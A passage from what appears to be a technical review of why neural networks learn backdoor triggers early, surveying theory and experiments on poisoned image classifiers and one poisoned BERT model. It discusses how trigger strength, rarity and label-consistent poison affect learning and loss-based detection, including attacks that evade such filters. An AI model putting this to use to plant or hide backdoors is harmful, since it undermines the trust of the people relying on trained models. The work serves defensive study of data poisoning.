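When δ = 0.2 and s₂²/c = 10, raising s₁²/c from 20 to 2,000 lowers z₂ from 1.26 to 0.36. If δ has the opposite sign, as it does for a trigger with false labels, feature 1 counts against the labels of group 2, and the same change raises z₂ slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0.

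The theorem compares fully trained networks, so it doesn't show which of the two features a network learns first. The squared strength also depends on both a feature's size and how often it occurs. If n samples share a gradient component of length α, that component contributes nα² to s², which combines size and frequency in the same way as in the linear classifiers.

In one of their experiments, networks learned to tell low MNIST digits from high ones. The digits were coloured red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images. This relationship was mostly reversed in the test images, and an ordinary network was only 23.7% accurate on them. Accuracy rose to 68.4% with a penalty on large outputs, which should decouple the features according to their theory. But a quarter of the training labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them.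 Colour was the better predictor, so the network's reliance on it needs no special explanation. They also used the test data to choose the size of the penalty.

### Low frequencies first

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained networks on sums of ten sine waves. The networks fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that the time needed to learn a sine wave is proportional to the square of its frequency.

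Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not the frequency content of an image. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) examines the two separately. A single bright pixel is a high-frequency pattern in an image, but a rule that raises the score in proportion to that pixel's brightness is linear and varies slowly.

The rule has to vary faster when the trigger is faint, because the output must change from one label to another over a shorter distance α along v. This corresponds to a frequency proportional to 1/α. If the square law applied in that direction, halving the trigger's strength would double the frequency and make learning take four times as long. This is a rough estimate because it ignores how often the trigger occurs.

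Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explain the bias in the lazy regime. They split the function the network has to learn into eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar the output gradients of two inputs are. The network learns each eigenfunction at a rate given by its eigenvalue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies shortcut features with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues. But an eigenvalue also depends on how common a pattern is in the data. In the linear classifier with squared loss, the rate along the trigger was about 1 + πα²/2, so making the trigger rarer lowers this rate towards the rate for noise.

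*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) applied the idea to backdoors by training BERT, a language model, on poisoned film reviews and tracking the frequencies of the clean and backdoor mappings. The backdoor mapping's high-frequency share was typically a hundred times smaller than the clean mapping's, and its low-frequency part converged faster. *ProtegoFed* (2026) likewise explains the difference by noting that a backdoor sends many inputs to one output, while the clean task sends different inputs to different outputs.

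The low frequency of the backdoor mapping is better evidence about the constant target than about the trigger. All triggered reviews have the same target output, and a constant function has no high-frequency part, so a low frequency is almost unavoidable. Any group of inputs with a single target output would look simple by this measure, with or without a trigger. The measurement also treats triggered reviews separately from clean ones, so it leaves out the jump in output when the trigger is added to a review.

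### Availability and predictivity

How reliably a feature indicates the label and how easily a network can extract it are different things. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call them predictivity and availability, and criticise Pezeshki and colleagues' notion of strength for mixing the two. To vary them separately, they generated two correlated features z_s and z_c (for shortcut and core), each of which points to the right label with its own probability. They then embedded both in a 100-dimensional input,

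x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random unit vectors. Predictivity is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label, and the scale factors a_s and a_c control availability. The researchers compared a trained network's reliance on each feature with that of the statistically optimal classifier.

Linear networks were nearly unbiased, while networks with ReLU or tanh units relied too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks more so. With a large enough difference in scale, a network preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For a very wide ReLU network, with an approximated kernel, Hermann and colleagues proved that the sensitivity to feature 1 minus the sensitivity to feature 2 has the sign of

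a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where μᵢ is a measure of predictivity, the distance of the class mean from zero in units of the feature's noise. Availability can therefore make up for low predictivity in direct proportion.

A trigger's predictivity is 100% on the inputs that contain it but barely above chance over the whole dataset. With two balanced classes and 1% poison, predicting the target class when the trigger is present and guessing otherwise is right 50.5% of the time, which gives μ = 0.0125. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28. By this formula, the trigger would have to be about 100 times as available as the core feature for the network to prefer it. This calculation applies a theorem about Gaussian features outside its assumptions, and a backdoor can work without the network preferring the trigger overall, because the two features matter on different inputs. But it still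 shows how much of a typical shortcut's advantage comes from appearing in many inputs.

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images containing a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network favoured it even if it was less predictive. In bird photos, covering or shrinking the background made the network rely more on the bird. So a trigger spread over the whole image should be easier to learn than a small patch in the corner.

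### When the network changes its features

The theorems of Pezeshki, Cao and Hermann and their colleagues all rely on the lazy regime. A newer result in the same regime, from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), gives a simple condition for a network to learn the spurious feature faster at first,

b_s(2q − 1) > b_c,

where b_s and b_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and q is the share of samples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If q = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong. For a trigger, the average agreement 2q − 1 becomes roughly the poison fraction, so 1% poison requires a hundred times the strength.

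*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network whose features change during training. Every input has d coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the first two coordinates differ (the XOR function), so neither has a linear effect on the label by itself. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label in all but a small minority of samples.

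Leaving out constants and logarithms, a neuron's weight on the shortcut at first grows by

η(|w| + θ)

per step, where η is the learning rate and θ the scale of the starting weights. The weight on the XOR feature grows by η(|w| + θ/√d). Both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of about √d. Once the network classifies most samples confidently from the shortcut, their gradients shrink and the XOR feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network then gets nearly every majority sample right and nearly every minority sample wrong, even with as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

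The proof of that last stage assumes that the minority's share shrinks faster than 1/log d. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a larger minority, the network did learn XOR after about 500 steps, and it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. A simple feature therefore doesn't always shut out a complex one permanently, contrary to the impression given by Shah and colleagues. The result also agrees with experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024), where simpler or stronger spurious features slowed the learning of core features, and the two didn't always have separate learning phases.

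A trigger easily meets the condition on the minority if no clean sample contains it, but it is rare. Early in training, the shortcut's growth rate is proportional to its average agreement with the label. For a pattern with strength 1 that appears in 1% of samples, the same calculation gives a rate about a hundred times smaller, while the XOR feature grows as before. A rare trigger therefore does not get the exponential head start unless it is also strong. It also cannot suppress the clean features, because it raises the margin of only 1% of the samples. This helps the attacker, who needs clean accuracy to stay high.

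### Rare shortcuts

Few studies of shortcuts look at rare ones. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand training images of one class, without changing their labels. They counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

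For one of their patterns, three images were enough to raise this count significantly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each of which has at least 50,000 training images. In MNIST, three images are about one in 2,000 of the class. The gradient starvation bound allows a confidence of only about 50.1% at that frequency, so its assumptions must fail here. For instance, some real images are harder to classify than others, and a pattern can still receive a gradient from a hard one.

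But the pattern was random noise covering the whole image, with pixel values up to 1. Its length before clipping is about 16, while an MNIST digit's is roughly 9. Noise patterns generally had more effect than small patterns, as the pixel-footprint results suggest. A rise of 0.1 in probability is also a much smaller effect than that of a working backdoor, which has to change the predicted label.

The number of examples may matter more than their share. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a rule is

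L + N D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of samples and D the average number of extra bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. With little data, the cheapest rule is a simple one. With more data, a complex rule that predicts better pays for itself.

They don't apply this to backdoors, but the calculation is short. If a model without the trigger rule gives the attacker's label a probability of 1%, each poisoned sample takes 6.6 bits to encode. A hundred of them take about 660 bits, so adding the trigger rule shortens the description if the rule itself takes fewer bits than that. Doubling the clean data changes neither the bits needed for the poisoned samples nor the bits needed for the rule, so the model needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, not a fixed fraction. This is close to what Souly and colleagues found and differs from the formulas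 of Seddik and Seddik.

The calculation assumes that networks learn the rules an ideal compressor would use. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with a watermark in the last column of pixels. A larger set of watermark patterns takes more bits to describe, so they varied the number of patterns. They found that networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. However, their watermarks were common, and the theory predicts which rule a network ends up with, not how early in training it learns that rule.

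### Is "simple" another word for "learned first"?

Simplicity can't explain why networks learn a feature first if researchers call the feature simple because networks learn it first. Hermann and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning with the bird photos. They see that the network relies on the background more than its predictivity justifies, and infer that the background is more available. They then test this inference by shrinking the background, so their claim does more than restate the original observation.

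Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. Earlier work therefore showed simplicity bias mainly on partly artificial datasets where the features are obvious. They give a formal definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Other researchers measure simplicity separately from the order of learning. Shah and colleagues count linear pieces. Earlier work described by Hermann and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could read each feature from an untrained network. This typically predicted which of two equally predictive features the trained network would rely on. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) measures how much computation it takes to extract a feature, and separately examines when the network learns it. The textbook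 *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an experiment in which networks relied on colour over scale, scale over shape, and shape over orientation. Colour was also the simplest according to an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

Not all of these measures are fully independent. Marty and colleagues estimate description length with prequential coding, which adds up a learner's prediction errors as it sees more data. A rule that the learner picks up from few examples therefore gets a short description, and they acknowledge that the length depends on the learner. Description length estimated this way reflects how much data a rule takes to learn. That is different from how early the rule is learned in a single training run, but the two are likely to be related.

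The measures of simplicity can also disagree, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out for the literature in general. A one-pixel trigger needs only one linear piece and has a very short description, but its small size makes it one of the least available features in an image. Anyone who explains a backdoor by its simplicity has to choose a measure before looking at the learning curves. The choice matters because *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that networks do not always learn the small patches of the BadNets attack early.

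### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, nothing in the data distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The dataset looked plausible, but networks trained on it tended to classify photos with an added hat as cats. ImageNet also contains triggers that no attacker put there. For example, adding a tennis ball to another photo can make a classifier label it "tennis ball", which is a backdoor by most definitions.

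If rare natural photos share a distinctive pattern and a label, their gradients share a component, just as the gradients of poisoned samples do. A common gradient direction can therefore help explain how a network learns a trigger, but it isn't enough to tell us whether the trigger is an attack.

To detect poisoned samples anyway, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be the average output on samples with the feature, measured as the margin of the correct training label, when k other training samples contain it. The feature's strength is

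s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the benefit of one more example. The assumption is that, at a chosen k, the trigger has a higher strength than every other feature that occurs in the same number of samples. It doesn't compare a rare trigger with the common features of the clean task.

They justify it by noting that when a backdoor succeeds, g is low without poison and high with it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. The steep rise may not be at the chosen k. To check, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of several attacks, and used the estimated strengths to rank samples by how likely they were to be poisoned. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the ranking scored at least 97 for seven attacks and 60.9 for the eighth, which had 5% poison. Half of that dataset already contained so many poisoned samples that adding more made no difference, so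 the measured strength was about zero. With random subsets of 30%, the score rose to 99.3.

Strength here means the effect of an additional poisoned sample on a fully trained network, so it doesn't show how early the network learned the trigger.

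## Are poisoned samples in fact learned first?

The most direct way to see when a network learns a trigger is to record its training loss separately on poisoned and clean samples. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) were the first to do this systematically, in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the training images, and trained a small image classifier, WideResNet-16-1, from scratch on each poisoned dataset.

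Under all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few epochs. Under six of them, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. The other three were SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on correctly labelled images, and FC and LBA, which work through the network's internal features. Li and colleagues report that the loss on poisoned samples generally falls faster for more successful attacks, and FC had the lowest success rate of the nine, at 88.5%. The loss also fell faster when a larger fraction of the data was poisoned.

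In *DLP*, Ying and Wu (2023) saw the same order when they tracked training accuracy instead of loss. They tested BadNets and SIG with the same dataset, network and poison fraction, so their result confirms the earlier measurement but doesn't extend it to new conditions.

Part of the early gap in loss comes from label frequencies rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker draws 5,000 images evenly from the ten classes and gives them all one label. That label then covers 19% of the training set, and each of the others covers 9%. A network that has learned only these frequencies has an average loss of 1.66 on the poisoned samples and 2.33 on the clean ones. Label frequencies alone can't bring the poisoned loss near zero, so a loss near zero after two epochs means that the network has learned to detect the trigger.

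The poison fraction also favours the trigger. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so at 10% there are as many poisoned samples as images in a class. If the trigger competes with each clean feature separately, as in Li and Liu's convolutional model, it is hardly at a disadvantage here. These curves are therefore weak evidence about a trigger that appears in 0.1% of the images.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the backdoor task being easier than the clean one. Any ordinary dataset contains hard images that take many epochs to learn, and these keep the average clean loss high, while every poisoned image contains the same easy clue. They add that a trigger must be easy to learn, or the attack would fail or need far more poisoned samples. The finding is therefore partly a selection effect, because researchers publish attacks that work, and an attack with a slowly learned trigger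 is less likely to be among the nine in a comparison.

The evidence was already mixed in 2021. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study, limited to simple BadNets attacks, in which networks were more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones early in training.

### A patch that networks learn late

*BackdoorBench* repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, PreAct-ResNet18, and varied the poison fraction and trigger strength. It tested BadNets, SIG and Blended, which mixes a second picture into the whole image. In most settings, the loss again fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones, and the gap was larger with more poison or a stronger trigger. But in some BadNets settings, the loss fell more slowly on the poisoned samples, even though the attack success rate was high by the end of training.

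The suggested reason is data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images that makes a network less sensitive to position. A common form of cropping shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction, which leaves a 3-by-3 patch in the corner fully visible only 31% of the time and removes it completely 40% of the time. Li and colleagues trained their attacked networks without augmentation because it weakens backdoors, so the two sets of BadNets results don't necessarily conflict.

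Augmentation could also make the loss curve misleading. When the crop removes the patch, it leaves an ordinary image with a false label. A network that had learned both the trigger and the clean task perfectly would still predict the image's true class, so the average loss on poisoned samples would stay high. If the benchmark computed its losses on the augmented images, the loss could therefore fall slowly because the trigger was often missing rather than because the network was slow to learn it. Measuring the attack success rate on complete triggered images after each epoch would distinguish between these explanations.

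### Long, consistent gradients and slow learning

*BackdoorBench* also measured the gradient signal-to-noise ratio for the Blended attack. For a single weight, this is the squared mean of the per-sample gradients divided by their variance, so it is high when most samples push the weight in the same direction. Averaged over all weights, the ratio was much higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poison fraction and trigger strength tested, especially in the early epochs.

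This nearly measures alignment, but the shared label could produce the same result without a trigger, and *BackdoorBench* attributes the gap to the shared target class. The comparison lacks a control group of images with the same false label but no trigger.

The poisoned gradients were also much longer than the clean ones in every setting. Yet when only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, the network didn't learn the poisoned ones quickly. In CIFAR-10 that is just 50 images, so with a batch size of 128, only about one batch in eight would contain any. *BackdoorBench* concludes that the poisoned samples together were too weak to dominate the updates. So even if their gradients are long and consistent, the network can fail to learn the backdoor early when those gradients are a small part of the total.

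The forgetting ratio supports the same conclusion. It is the share of training samples for which the network predicts the given label in one epoch and a different one in the next. For poisoned samples, the ratio fell as the poison fraction and the trigger strength rose, and it dropped below the ratio for clean samples only when both were high enough. With a rare or faint trigger, the network kept forgetting poisoned samples it had already fitted. One would expect this if updates from clean batches partly undo what the network learned from the last poisoned batch.

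### A simple branch beside the main network

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, built a network with two branches and observed which one learned the backdoor. One branch was a WideResNet-16-1. The other was a shortcut with only two convolutional blocks, each with an attention mechanism that highlights parts of the image. Both branches fed the same final classifier, and the prediction was the average of the class probabilities from each branch.

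During the first five epochs, under five attacks, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main branch. After one epoch with BadNets, the shortcut's features for most poisoned images formed a tight cluster, while the main branch's features for them were spread out, often near the images' true classes.

With only the ordinary classification loss, the main branch eventually learned the backdoor too, and the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore added loss terms to keep the backdoor in the shortcut, and they remove the shortcut after training as a defence.

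Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to each branch's logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. For N poisoned samples in a batch, they write

Σ ∇_z L ≈ N · g_trigger,

which means that the samples' gradients add up instead of cancelling. They then argue that the shortcut responds more strongly to this common signal. Its attention mechanism amplifies the part of the image with the trigger, and a shallow network is more sensitive to simple patterns, as work on simplicity bias suggests. For poisoned images, a small change to the shortcut's weights should therefore change its features much more than a similar change would in the main branch.

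The first step is true at the start of training because an untrained classifier's logit gradient depends almost entirely on the label. This doesn't depend on the trigger, and the sum would be just as large for N clean photos of trucks. The trigger matters only once the gradient reaches the weights that process the image, which the equation doesn't cover.

Zhu and colleagues checked the argument by measuring logit gradients under eight attacks. Before training, the two branches' gradients had almost the same length and a cosine similarity above 0.99 for both poisoned and clean samples. During the first six epochs, the ratio of the shortcut's gradient to the main branch's stayed near 1 for clean samples. For poisoned samples, it rose above 20 under BadNets and above 1,000 under SIG and PCBA, two attacks with correct labels.

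These numbers look dramatic, but they follow largely from the way the model combines its branches. Let p_h be the probability that the shortcut gives to a sample's label and p_o the probability from the main branch. If each branch puts the rest of its probability on one other class, the ratio of the two gradients is

p_h(1 − p_h) / (p_o(1 − p_o)).

The two branches make nearly the same prediction before training, so the ratio starts near 1. Once the shortcut gives the label a probability of 50% and the main branch still gives it 1%, the ratio is about 25. A high ratio can therefore result from the shortcut's lead. It can also prolong that lead, because the branch with the better prediction receives more of the gradient. Averaging the branches' logits instead of their probabilities would give both the same logit gradient throughout training.

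The largest ratios are harder to interpret because the ratio alone doesn't show whether the main branch has barely begun to fit a sample or has fitted it almost perfectly. The numerator can't exceed 0.25, so for a single sample, a ratio above 1,000 means that p_o is either below about 0.025%, in the first case, or above about 99.975%, in the second. Under SIG and PCBA, the label matches the content of the image, so the main branch could predict it with near certainty without using the trigger.

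None of the measurements compares two poisoned samples with each other. The cosine above 0.99 is between two branches on the same data, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the features respond to changes in the weights. The experiment is better evidence that detecting these triggers takes less capacity than classifying the photos, since two convolutional blocks are enough to detect the triggers but not to classify the photos well. That helps explain why a trigger can be quick to learn, whether or not the poisoned gradients align.

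### How the order differs between attacks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, looked at whether attacks differ in ways that an average loss might not show. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs without augmentation and tracked the activations of its last hidden layer. They also estimated the mutual information between these activations and the input, which measures how much the activations reveal about the particular input image.

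Images poisoned with BadNets formed their own cluster early in training. This cluster later split into smaller ones based on what the images showed, and the activations still contained a lot of information about each image. Images poisoned with the Blended attack also formed a compact cluster early, but the network then discarded almost everything about them except the trigger, and the mutual information between the images and their activations fell to nearly zero.

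The other two attacks developed more slowly. WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Its poisoned images stayed mixed with the clean ones until the later phases of training, when they separated into a looser cluster. The label-consistent attack perturbs images of the target class and adds a patch without changing their labels. Its poisoned images began scattered among the clean classes and gradually merged into the target class.

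The attacks used different poison fractions, which complicates the comparison. The first three poisoned 10% of every class, while the label-consistent attack poisoned 25% of the target class, or 2.5% of all images. The clusters also come from t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. Neighbours on the map are usually neighbours in the data, but the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable.

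The early BadNets cluster could just as easily be a result of learning the trigger as a sign that the gradients were aligned beforehand. The maps do show that how early poisoned images separate from clean ones depends on the attack, even at the same poison fraction. WaNet images were still mixed with clean ones when BadNets and Blended images had already separated.

### Average loss and the loss of each sample

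Li and colleagues found that removing the samples with the lowest losses early in training doesn't work well as a defense. The average loss of poisoned samples is near zero, but some can still have a high loss and escape removal. A few are enough to implant a backdoor, since some of the attacks they tested succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. By about epoch 20, many clean samples also have a low loss.

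The problem gets worse when poison is rare. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and have an average loss of 0.1, while the clean images have an average loss of 1. If a fifth of the clean images are easy and already have losses below 0.1, that is 9,900 images, almost twenty times the number of poisoned ones. The average curves would be far apart, but most of the samples with the lowest losses would still be clean. By the time such a network has learned the trigger, it has also learned part of the clean task, though not all of it.

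To widen the gap, Li and colleagues reversed the sign of a sample's loss whenever it fell below 0.5, so that training pushed the loss back up. The losses of clean samples tend to stay near this threshold, while those of poisoned samples still tend to fall below it. After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest losses. Without the reversal, the isolated set contained many clean samples, even for BadNets at a poison fraction of 10%.

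The modified filter can fail too. *BackdoorBench* applied it to the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 and examined the 500 samples that the filter isolated. At a poison fraction of 10% all 500 were poisoned, and at 5% none were. The result at 10% may overstate how well the filter detects poison. If the 10% refers to the whole training set, an attack that uses only images of the target class has to poison every one of them, so the filter could succeed just because that class was easy to learn. At 5%, where the filter failed, half of the class was still clean.

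In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, using the same method as a detector against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. All ten had success rates above 90%, so the network had learned every backdoor by the end of training.

| Attack | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 90.2% | 10.3% |
| BadNets | 86.4% | 3.9% |
| SIG | 85.1% | 8.3% |
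| Trojan | 85.0% | 4.8% |
| WaNet | 78.6% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive Patch | 55.8% | 3.6% |
| ISSBA | 52.8% | 3.5% |
| Adaptive Blend | 50.2% | 3.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Narcissus | 1.8% | 2.8% |

For Narcissus, the filter flagged a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones, so an unusually low loss did not indicate poison. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus both keep the correct labels and change the images only slightly. Correct labels can't fully explain the filter's poor results, because SIG keeps them too and the filter found 85% of its samples. Attackers can also design poisoned samples so that networks don't learn them noticeably early.

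Even with the good results, many of the flagged samples would be clean. If 1% of the images were poisoned, the BadNets figures would give roughly 2,360 flagged images, of which 432 (18%) would be poisoned.

The filter's success also depends on how common each class is. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of the ten classes and gave the poisoned samples the label of the one large class. When the large class was twice the size of the others, the share of BadNets samples found fell from 86.4% to 23.6%. When it was ten times the size, the filter found none. They attribute this to the small number of poisoned samples the filter isolates, often only two or three.

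Class frequencies probably contribute as well. In the second case, more than half of the clean images belong to the large class. A network that favours this class has a low loss on its clean images, so the poisoned samples no longer stand out. The network may still learn the trigger just as early as before, since the filter only ranks the poisoned samples against the clean data. This is a reason not to read the percentages in the table as learning times.

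### Do faint, rare and varied triggers take longer?

The gradient account predicts that networks learn a trigger later if it is faint, rare, or different in each sample. The evidence for rarity is the most consistent. Both Li and colleagues and *BackdoorBench* found that the loss on poisoned samples fell faster when a larger fraction of the training data was poisoned, and rare poisoned samples were also easier to forget.

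Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor took longer to learn than the two epochs in the 2021 curves. When they trained a network on a balanced dataset with BadNets poison, the attack success rate was 83% after 20 epochs, 94% after 50 and 99% after 100. They used Adam, random cropping and flipping, and a different network, any of which might explain the delay. Still, a network can take dozens of epochs to finish learning even a simple patch.

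But rarity is a weak test of the account, because almost any theory of learning predicts that a network learns a pattern sooner when it sees more examples. The account predicts, more specifically, that a network should learn poisoned samples sooner than an equally large group of mislabelled images with no common trigger. None of these studies included such a group.

The results on trigger strength also agree with the prediction. In *BackdoorBench*, stronger versions of Blended and SIG made the loss on poisoned samples fall faster. This is a somewhat better test because only the trigger changes, while the poison fraction and the poisoned samples' labels stay the same. It still doesn't isolate alignment, because a stronger trigger makes the gradients longer as well as more similar, and is easier to distinguish from ordinary variation between images.

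The evidence is mixed for triggers that vary between images. WaNet changes the pixels of each image differently, so there is no fixed vector v, and its samples separated late in the activation maps, as predicted. ISSBA also makes a different change to each image, and its samples were harder for the loss filter to find than those of BadNets. But the filter found 79% of the WaNet samples, not far below the 86% for BadNets.

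The clearest exception is an attack called Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for every image. Li and colleagues found that its poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs, as was that of the fixed BadNets patch. *BackdoorBench* notes that a trained generator produces these triggers with no limit on their visibility, and that they are often very conspicuous. Their strength may make up for their variety. They may also share local shapes or textures, in which case their gradients could align in the convolutional filters, as gradients can for a patch that moves around the image.

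## Has a single backdoor direction been measured?

Loss curves show when a network learns its poisoned samples, but not whether their gradients pointed the same way. To test that directly, one would compute the gradients of a few hundred poisoned samples in the first epochs and take the cosine between every pair. None of the studies below reports these cosines. They measure the angle between the average clean and average poisoned gradients, the shape of single gradients, directions in the activations of trained models, or traces in their weights.

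### A backdoor stage and a clean stage

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) treat backdoor training as two tasks learned one after the other. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under three attacks, the attack success rate rose within about ten epochs each time, while clean accuracy took much longer to level off. They therefore divide training into a short backdoor stage and a long clean stage, and ask why the clean stage doesn't erase the backdoor.

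Zhang and colleagues answer with the linear approximation from the lazy regime, expanded around θ_b, the weights at the end of the backdoor stage. If clean training moves the weights to θ_c, the output on a triggered input x_b changes by about ∇f(x_b; θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b). They assume that the gradient on every triggered input is perpendicular to this movement, so the change is zero and the backdoor survives. But within this approximation, that amounts to assuming that the outputs don't change, so the theorem adds little to its premise.

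They also derive a bound without that assumption. After the clean stage, the squared error on triggered inputs is at most twice the earlier error plus twice the average squared change in the triggered outputs. That average change is at most

(1/n_b) · ‖K⁻¹‖² · ‖e‖² · Σ (∇f(x_c)·∇f(x_b))²,

where n_b is the number of triggered inputs, K holds the dot products between the gradients of clean samples, e holds the errors that remain on clean samples when the clean stage begins, and the sum runs over all pairs of one clean and one triggered input. Little overlap between clean and triggered gradients therefore protects the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues treat the other factors as constants, but K⁻¹ is very large when some clean gradients nearly duplicate others, and the bound then guarantees little. Their proof also inverts a matrix that has no inverse if the network has more weights than training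 samples. This is repairable, because the shortest weight change that fits the clean data obeys the same bound.

This argument holds even if the poisoned gradients point in different directions. A hundred triggered inputs could have mutually perpendicular gradients, and the backdoor would still survive if each gradient was perpendicular to the clean update.

To check the two-stage view, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training on mixed data with training in two separate stages, first 10 epochs on the poisoned dataset and then 100 epochs on clean data alone. They used the BadNets attack and measured the angle between the average clean gradient and the average poisoned gradient.

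| Training | Measured | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data throughout | after 10 epochs | 1.00 | 0.71 | 72° |
| Mixed data throughout | at epoch 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 79° |
| Two separate stages | after the poisoned stage | 1.00 | 0.73 | 71° |
| Two separate stages | after the clean stage | 1.00 | 0.91 | 73° |

The backdoor persisted through 100 epochs of training without poisoned samples, which is good evidence that clean training barely affects it. The evidence for two distinct stages is weaker, because the network had learned much of the clean task alongside the backdoor. After ten epochs it already classified 71% of clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

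The first angle is also limited evidence about early learning. The attack success rate was 1.00 by epoch 10, so the angle describes the gradients after the network had already learned the backdoor.

### Is 72 degrees a right angle?

To get these angles, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,024 clean and 1,024 poisoned samples, averaged the whole-network gradients within each batch, and measured the angle between the two averages. They treat angles of about 70 degrees as orthogonal, a rule of thumb from a 2022 study of forgetting in wide networks.

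The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.30, far larger than chance would produce. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always within a tenth of a degree of perpendicular. If the two average gradients are equally long, a small step along the clean gradient lowers the poisoned loss by about 0.3 times as much as the clean loss. So clean training was still helping the model learn the backdoor at epoch 10. At epoch 100 the cosine was 0.19.

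Averaging makes the angle harder to interpret. Let ρ be the average cosine between two samples of the same group, and χ the average cosine between a clean and a poisoned sample. If all gradients have the same length and ρ is the same in both groups, the cosine between the averages of two batches of n samples is about

χ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For n = 1,024, a value of 0.30 can come from ρ = 0.9 and χ = 0.27, where all poisoned gradients point in nearly the same direction. It can also come from ρ = 0.03 and χ = 0.009, where any two of them are almost perpendicular. So we can't determine from the angle between the averages whether the poisoned gradients point in similar directions.

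Comparing two batches of poisoned samples would have tested for a single backdoor direction, but there is no figure for that comparison. The results do include angles of 31 and 42 degrees for an unpoisoned network, presumably between two batches of clean images. If so, the same formula with χ = ρ gives an average cosine between two clean gradients of about 0.006 after 10 epochs and 0.003 after 100.

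Early learning also doesn't seem to need a near-right angle. All 13 attacks with reported angles had success rates of at least 93% by epoch 10, but only BadNets had reached 70 degrees by then, and only seven had by epoch 100. The composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, had a success rate of 93% at epoch 10 with an angle of 40 degrees.

An even clearer case came from replacing the network's ReLU units with Softplus, a smooth alternative. At epoch 10, BadNets had a 99% success rate, while clean accuracy was only 22%. This was the backdoor's largest lead of any run in the study, and the angle was 38 degrees.

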